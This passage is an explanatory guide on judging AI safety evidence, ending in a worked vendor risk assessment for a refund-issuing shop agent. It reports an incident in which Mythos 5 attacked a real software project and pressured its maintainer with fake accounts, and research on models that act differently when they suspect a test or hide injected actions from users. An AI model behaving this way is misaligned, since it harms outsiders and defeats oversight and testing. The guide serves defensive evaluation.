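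Another remedy is to build the test from real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which testers take past conversations with users, remove identifying details and have the new model continue from the same starting point. A deployer could do this with its own records. The method is less useful for a new kind of agent, because no past conversations resemble the ones it will have. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside testers meaningful access and strengthening safeguards after release, when failures that testing missed can still do harm.

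### The UK institute's replay of its July incident

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from a July 2026 test that went wrong, in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters to see the full range of what models could do.

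In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The model had described its targets as simulated.

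Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that was an honest mistake. They started from the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work it was relying on, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the team asked the model directly about the maintainer.

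With about four edits, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, the model kept attacking in every run the team observed. When the team also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 30%.

Other models also attacked in situations where their answers to questions stated that attacking would cause real harm. A model's answers to benchmark questions about whether an action is acceptable can therefore be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task.

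The second part of the study tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
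| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the job were easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it is one of the newer Anthropic models that often suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement since Mythos 5 to better alignment.

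GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for another reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated. A model might attack more when it treats its targets as fake, so the 32% could be too high. However, the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and in July Mythos 5 had also described its targets as fabricated when they were real.

For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated. A buyer can apply the same rule when a supplier dismisses a failed test because the model said it was simulated. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised the test deserves less weight. The study covered only hacking exercises, run without the usual cyber filters, so its percentages are not estimates of how an office assistant would behave.

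### Whether safety scores mostly track ability

A safety score that still holds for the current model can also give a buyer little information beyond how capable the model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general ability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

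Recent results don't follow one pattern. The table compares models with stronger or newer ones from the same developer.

| Models | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 | AISI's simulated exercises | Attempted attacks rose from 8% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | AISI's simulated exercises | Rose from 0% to 7% to 32% |
| Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI's random jailbreaks | More universal jailbreaks overall |
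| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan's cheating test | Cheating fell from 14.1% to 4.1% |

The first three comparisons go against the 2024 finding. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that ability may have made things worse in AISI's exercises, because practical obstacles stop a more capable model less often. CAISI also found that more capable agents were not consistently harder to hijack. The four comparisons are too few, and their tests too different, to give a meaningful correlation, but they are enough to show that a buyer can't substitute a high ability score for a safety test.

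The 2024 concern could still apply to individual benchmarks. One sign is that safety scores, charted against general ability, rise almost in a straight line. Artificial Analysis publishes such a chart for its Safety Index, and Gray Swan allows anyone to reuse the data behind its own charts. A buyer who sees a straight line should compare models of similar ability, where any remaining difference is more likely to come from the developer's work on safety. A low failure rate is still worth having even if it comes from ability alone, but the supplier's next model may fail more often if it is smaller and cheaper.

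## How to build a vendor risk assessment from this evidence

Published scores go out of date quickly and often describe a different product from the one a buyer will use, so a vendor risk assessment also needs a test of the buyer's own system. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided against using them. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but companies would not necessarily deploy a model because it scored well. People working on products or policy often found public benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, and some built their own tests. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a buyer can sensibly do the same, using published results to rule out models and its own test to decide whether to approve one that remains.

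### Describe the use and who could be hurt

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has already added these abilities to its customer-service software.

The shop's software supplier offers two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both have successors, but outsiders have had longer to test these two. The published results for these models are real, while the shop, its figures and its own test results are invented.

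The assessment starts with the use, because the same model would create different risks in a different job. The shop writes down:

- **Who can reach the agent:** anyone with an email address
- **What it can read:** emails, attachments, order histories, names and addresses
- **What it can do:** reply to customers, issue refunds and pass cases to staff
- **Volume:** 40,000 emails a month, including an estimated 200 dishonest refund requests

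It then lists what could go wrong, who would suffer and what a tester would see if it happened.

| Hazard | Who is hurt | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest customer talks the agent into a refund | The shop | A refund that the written policy forbids |
| An email contains hidden instructions | Customers and the shop | A refund or message that serves the attacker |
| The agent reveals a customer's details to someone else | Customers | Personal data in a reply to the wrong person |
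| The agent refuses an honest request | Customers | No refund where the policy allows one |
| The agent invents a refund rule | Customers and the shop | A promise that appears nowhere in the policy |
| The agent closes a case without solving it | Customers | A closed case with no answer or refund |

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when a chatbot lacks an answer and invents one that sounds like policy.

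### Match each hazard to published evidence

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for refund fraud. It simulates a shop whose agent has 33 tools and a written policy. GPT-5.6 Sol plays a dishonest customer who can't see the policy, adapts to the agent's replies and persists after a refusal. The 17 scenarios include sending a refund to an unapproved destination, returning goods too late and obtaining someone else's purchase history. Each scenario has at least one harmless counterpart, such as a refund to a gift card already on the customer's account.

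GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 35.95% of the attacks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 28.19%. These failures include cases where the agent resisted the fraud but then didn't complete a refund that the policy allowed, so not every failure means lost money.

These results aren't enough to choose between the models. GPT failed in 55 of 153 attacks and Claude in 42 of 149. If the attacks were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 points in GPT's favour to 18 points in Claude's. The real uncertainty is larger because the attacks are 17 scenarios, each written in nine versions with different names and order details.

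The shop has a test result on hidden instructions for only one of its candidates. PromptArmor reports an attack success rate of 33.3%, plus or minus 6.7 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office tasks. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 10.0% but doesn't list Opus 4.8, and the shop shouldn't use one version's score for another.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results of the hijacking contest that CAISI helped to analyse. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply. The shop's staff could therefore read a normal-looking summary from an agent that had just obeyed a scammer. The contest did not test either of the shop's candidates.

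*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models as agents at a simulated bank, where they stopped between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 fraud attempts. This is weaker evidence for the shop because neither candidate was among the four models, each attempt ran only once, and the test included no harmless requests. The judge also read only the conversation, so it could miss an unsafe action that the agent didn't mention.

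The shop marks each source for the qualities that affect how much weight it deserves:

| Source | Version | Configuration | Attack | Judge | Age | Use in the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACT-Bench | Both candidates | Simulated shop, highest reasoning setting | Adaptive, from a dishonest customer | Program, plus a language model that people checked | November 2026 | Main evidence on refund fraud |
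| PromptArmor | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Office tasks, medium reasoning setting | Hidden instructions | Program | Undated page | Reason to test injections thoroughly |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Neither | Agents using tools, writing code or operating a computer | Hidden instructions written by people | Mostly a program and a language model together | March 2026, older models | Background |
| FraudBench | Neither | Simulated bank | Adaptive, from a dishonest caller | Language model reading conversations | August 2026 | Ideas for the shop's own test |
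| FAR.AI's leaderboard | GPT-5.6 Sol | Chat without tools | Static jailbreaks about weapons and cyberattacks | Language model that people checked | July 2026 | None for refunds or customer data |

### Why a good weapons score says little about refunds

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model failed in more than a third of TACT-Bench's attacks. The results are compatible because the tests require different skills.

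Training a model to refuse dangerous subjects probably gives it little practice at checking who is asking or applying a shop's rules, and a customer service agent has to do both. A safeguard against weapons questions can react to the subject, since few shoppers need to ask about nerve agents. But a dishonest refund request has the same subject as an honest one, and often the same wording, so the agent may have to check the delivery date in the order record or whether a claimed approval exists. It also has to confirm that an order belongs to the customer before giving out the address on it.

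The Safety Index doesn't yet cover malicious tool calls or disclosure of personal information, which Artificial Analysis has left for later versions.

### Record what no source covers

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community of security specialists, advises testers to decide on minimum coverage in advance and report every category of threat they didn't test. It treats gaps in coverage as findings. The shop therefore gives each gap its own line:

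- No published test uses the shop's refund policy, tools or filters.
- The shop has no independent injection result for Claude Opus 4.8.
- Only one TACT-Bench scenario concerns a customer's purchase history, which is too few to estimate how often either model leaks data.
- The shop has found no measurement of how often either model invents a refund rule.
- Nobody has tested the agent with attachments or in Spanish, which a tenth of the shop's customers use.

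Marking a hazard "not tested" in an assessment gives someone a reason to test it, whereas a blank space could mean that the hazard is harmless, irrelevant or forgotten.

### Put limits outside the model

A spending limit that exists only in a model's instructions is weak protection. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps.

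The shop builds its limits into the payment software, where the agent can't change them:

- Refunds go only to the original payment method.
- The agent can refund at most $100 per order and $2,000 per day in total.
- It can open only the orders of the customer whose identity the shop's login system has confirmed.
- Staff must approve anything else.

The first rule prevents the agent from sending a refund to an unapproved destination, whichever model the shop chooses. But fixed rules can't catch every lie. Hashemi Rad and colleagues added automatic checks that blocked an action when the records showed that it broke policy. With these checks, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 35.95% to 29.41%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 28.19% to 26.71%. Such checks can miss a violation that is evident only from the conversation. Repeating the policy to the model is no substitute for these controls,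 since the combined failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't fall when the researchers sent the full policy again just before an attack.

### Choose the attacks and the harmless requests

The shop tests two finished systems, one for each model, with its own policy documents, filters and payment limits. It uses a copy of its database filled with fictional customers. The tests include the search for policy documents because that step can affect the results. When Pai and Xian made Gemini 3.6 Flash find the bank's rules for itself, the share of fraud attempts it stopped fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

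One trial is a complete exchange of up to ten emails, because a dishonest customer can reply to a refusal. The shop prepares 300 trials for each of three hazards: refund fraud, hidden instructions and requests for other people's data. It draws the cases from past disputes, known frauds and staff experience, in roughly the proportions it expects to see.

Ordinary jailbreak collections would be a poor choice for testing customer-service agents. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion designed around a company's policy worked better against these agents than conventional jailbreaks did. Tests can also miss failures if the attacker has no planned strategy. In TACT-Bench, a simulated customer without one made GPT-5.6 Sol fail 22.22% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 fail 11.76% of the time. Claude failed more than twice as often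 when the customer had the same goals and a planned strategy.

Some attacks should also begin with a legitimate, unrelated request. The failure rates rose to 50.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.15% for Claude Opus 4.8 when the simulated customer first completed such a task in the same conversation.

If the shop uses a model to play the attacker, it must check that the attack took place. Pai and Xian chose a small model because models with stronger safety training often refused to play a fraudster, which would have made the bank's agents look safer. The shop replaces any trial in which the attacker gave up or never made the dishonest request.

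An outside firm could run the test, but the buyer needs to know what the firm's test covers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers can't tell whether a firm tests how a whole system behaves or just runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* lists warning signs of "jailbreak-only" services. The shop could ask a firm to show how it would detect an unauthorised refund, because a list of prompts alone is the wrong test for that risk.

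The shop also prepares 300 harmless requests and matches many of them to attacks. In one pair, a customer falsely claims that staff approved a late return, and another customer makes the same claim with the approval on file. An agent that refuses both blocks the fraud but also wrongly refuses an honest customer.

TACT-Bench shows why the harmless requests matter when a company adds a safeguard. A second model that reviewed the agent's proposed actions reduced attack failures for both candidates. But Hashemi Rad and colleagues also used a measure that credits an agent for refusing an attack only to the extent that it completes the matching honest requests. On that measure, both candidates scored slightly worse with the reviewer than without it.

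### How many trials the test needs

The shop wants to show that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the rule of three supports a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Some statisticians use a stricter two-sided interval, which requires about 370 attacks with no successes.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest attempts but will reject many good systems. The table lists larger tests that support the same claim while allowing a few successful attacks, and shows how often a system with a true attack success rate of 0.2% would pass each one.

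| Successful attacks allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 300 trials, sees one success and then extends the test to 473, it gives the system a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

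The trials must also be independent. Running 30 stories with ten sets of names and order numbers each produces 300 trials, but they may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, which would support a rate below about 10%. The shop should therefore focus on writing different stories.

The sample must also represent the attacks the shop expects. The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a new kind of fraud could succeed far more often. Each hazard needs its own 300 trials for the same reason. If the shop ran 100 trials per hazard and saw no successes, it could claim a rate below 1% for all the attacks combined, but only below 3% for data leaks.

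### Check the results by hand

A program can check most of the refunds by comparing the payment records with a list of what the policy allows in each case. This is more reliable than asking a language model whether the agent behaved well. In TACT-Bench, people agreed with the language-model judge on 95% of sampled refusals and 91% of sampled comparisons between written records. That is good enough to study a failure rate of 30%, but at a rate of 1%, errors of that size would outnumber the real failures.

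Leaks are harder to detect because an agent can reveal where someone lives without copying the address. The shop gives its fictional customers unusual names and addresses that a program can search for, and two people also read all 300 exchanges. If they read only 100 and found no leaks, as many as seven could plausibly remain among the other 200.

Refund staff judge the harmless requests without knowing which model handled them. They also check a sample of the agent's other replies for invented rules and cases closed without an answer. This will find common problems, but the shop records that it hasn't measured precisely how often either one occurs.

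### Set the threshold, then decide

The shop sets its thresholds before anyone sees a result, so that a manager who likes one of the products can't decide afterwards that four successful frauds were acceptable. A product passes only if no attack succeeds in any set of 300 and it handles at least 285 of the 300 harmless requests correctly.

The team also decides in advance what happens after a failure. It must find the cause, fix it and run a new test with fresh cases. If the team only repeated the test, the system would eventually pass by luck. A system with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each test, and a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

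These are the invented results. Systems A and B don't correspond to particular real models.

| Test | Threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds | 0 of 300 | 4 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions obeyed | 0 of 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Data revealed to the wrong person | 0 of 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless requests handled correctly | At least 285 of 300 | 291 | 288 |

System B passes and A doesn't, so the shop has enough evidence to approve B but not A, and it chooses B. This doesn't prove that B is safer. If the systems were equally vulnerable and four attacks succeeded in total, all four would be against the same system about one time in eight.

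A's failures are still useful. All four involved false claims that a parcel never arrived, so the shop decides that staff will handle those claims whichever model it uses. Because this only narrows what B may do, the shop just needs a short check that B passes them to staff correctly.

The shop then states the remaining risk in terms that its finance director can use:

Expected monthly loss = dishonest requests × success rate × average loss

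With 200 dishonest requests a month, a success rate of at most 1% and a maximum loss of $100 per request, the expected loss is at most $200 a month. This estimate assumes that future fraud resembles the test. If someone finds a trick that always works and shares it, the success rate could rise sharply, and the shop would have to rely on its daily limit. It could lose $2,000 a day until someone notices, so a member of staff checks the total every evening.

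The shop can't do a similar calculation for customer data, because it can't cap the harm from a leak or estimate the number of attempts. It accepts this risk only because the agent can open just one customer's records at a time. If the agent could access the whole database, the same test result would not be enough.

### Questions for the supplier

Several organisations publish questions that the shop can reuse. GovRAMP, which reviews cloud products for government buyers, advises buyers to request a supplier's existing documents before sending another form. Its *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) also recommends talking to an engineer who knows how the product works, not just a sales contact. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) asks suppliers for copies of any red-team analyses or an explanation of why they are unavailable.

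The shop adapts these into questions about its own case:

1. Which dated version of the model will we use, who hosts it and which filters are on?
2. Can we stay on that version, delay an update or return to an earlier one?
3. How much notice will you give before changing the model, and which changes are too small for notice?
4. Have you or anyone else attacked the complete product, and may we see the report?
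5. How often do injections succeed after one, ten and 100 attempts?
6. Which actions require a person's approval, and can the agent get around that step?
7. Do our logs show every email, tool call and refund?
8. Do you train on our customers' data, and how long do you keep it?
9. Which controls do we have to set up ourselves?

The fifth question matters because developers report injections differently. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.8 covers injections in four settings and, for some of them, shows how success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 gives a single score for one setting. The shop can't use these two documents to compare its candidates, and it is considering a different version than GPT-5.5.

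A supplier may answer with a completed standard questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has a section where suppliers justify their answers and provide evidence. A "yes" with nothing in that section is only the supplier's claim. Security certificates also need checking. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to check whether an assurance report covered risks specific to AI, since an ordinary security audit might not cover them.

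### Terms for the contract

An engineer's answer doesn't bind the supplier, so the shop puts the most important points in the contract. The shop chose the periods below itself.

| Subject | What the shop asks for | What it does if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the model or filters, and same-day notice of urgent fixes | Uses a dated version and runs a short test every week |
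| Choice of version | The right to keep the tested version for six months and to undo an update | Keeps a second model tested and ready |
| Right to test | Written permission to attack its own system and show the results to its insurer | Looks for another supplier |
| Incident reports | Notice within 48 hours of any attack or leak that could affect the shop, including one at another customer | Lowers the daily refund limit |
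| Logs | A full record of the agent's actions for 12 months | Records refunds and data access in its own software |

The shop should be least flexible about the contract term that permits testing. Without it, the supplier might treat 900 simulated attacks as misuse and suspend the account. A small shop has little bargaining power with a large developer, but the software supplier between them may be more willing to negotiate.

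### When to test again

The approval covers the system the shop tested, so a change to that system or to the attacks against it should prompt another test.

| What happened | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The model, its filters or its reasoning setting changed | Repeats the whole test with new cases |
| The agent got a new tool or a higher refund limit | Repeats the attacks that could exploit it, and the harmless requests |
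| The refund policy changed | Repeats the refund-fraud and harmless sets |
| Researchers published an attack that works on this model or a close relative | Adds that kind of attack and repeats the relevant set |
| An attack succeeded, or refunds rose without explanation | Stops automatic refunds until it finds the cause |
| Six months passed without any of these | Repeats the whole test with new cases |

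The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year. That is a reasonable minimum for the supplier's general controls, but too infrequent for an agent whose model may change several times a year.

### Common errors in the written assessment

A safety report card is evidence of what its tests measured, so an auditor would also need to know whether those tests bear on refunds. Assessors are most often tempted to copy a rank or grade into the file and treat the hazard as covered, and publishers sometimes encourage this. Sima, for example, promoted RiskRubric's report cards as "audit-ready evidence" for a company's risk register. The table shows four weak entries and how to improve them.

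| Weak entry | Problem | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5.6 Sol ranks joint first for security." | No date, source or type of attack | "In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 static attacks about weapons and cyberattacks. This says little about refund fraud." |
| "GPT-6 Astra resists injections better than Claude Fable 5.2." | The difference could be due to chance | "PromptArmor gives 7.6% ± 3.8 and 10.0% ± 4.2 on an undated page, viewed December 4, 2026. The difference is too small to rank them." |
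| "The agent passed 300 tests." | Repeats counted as separate cases | "The agent passed 30 scenarios, each in ten versions." |
| "Data leaks: no problems found." | Nobody looked | "Data leaks: no relevant published test. Our own test starts on November 30." |

Web pages change, so the shop also saves a copy of each source on the day it reads it.

### A completed record

The shop's final record is about two pages long. A real record would also give the model's exact name, including its date, and link to the full test results.

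| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and use | System B reads customers' emails and issues refunds of up to $100 |
| Date and owner | Approved December 4, 2026; head of customer service |
| Who could be hurt | Customers, through leaks or wrongful refusals; the shop, through fraud |
| Limits outside the model | Original payment method only; $100 per order; $2,000 per day; one customer's records at a time |
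| Main published evidence | TACT-Bench, November 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 35.95% of attacks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 28.19%. The sample is too small to choose between them, but both rates are too high to rely on the model alone |
| Evidence set aside | FAR.AI's leaderboard, July 2026: no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attacks concerned weapons and cyberattacks |
| Thresholds, set November 23 | No successes in 300 attacks for each of three hazards; at least 285 of 300 harmless requests handled correctly |
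| Own test, November 30 to December 2 | Refund fraud 0 of 300; hidden instructions 0 of 300; data leaks 0 of 300; harmless requests 288 of 300 |
| Who checked the results | A program checked all payments; two people read all 300 exchanges in the data set; refund staff judged the harmless requests |
| Not tested | Spanish emails, attachments, and how often the agent invents rules or closes cases unsolved |
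| Remaining fraud risk | Below 1% of attempts like those tested, with 95% confidence; expected loss of at most $200 a month; up to $2,000 a day if a new trick spreads |
| Remaining risk to customers | Below 1% of tested kinds of data request, with 95% confidence, but the harm has no upper limit; between 2% and 7% of honest requests may go wrong |
| Supplier's answers | Agreed to 30 days' notice and to testing; gave injection results for a single attempt only, so the shop has asked for results after ten and 100 |
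| Decision | Approve for English emails without attachments; staff handle all other emails and all claims of missing parcels |
| Next test | June 4, 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, limits or policy change, or after any successful attack |
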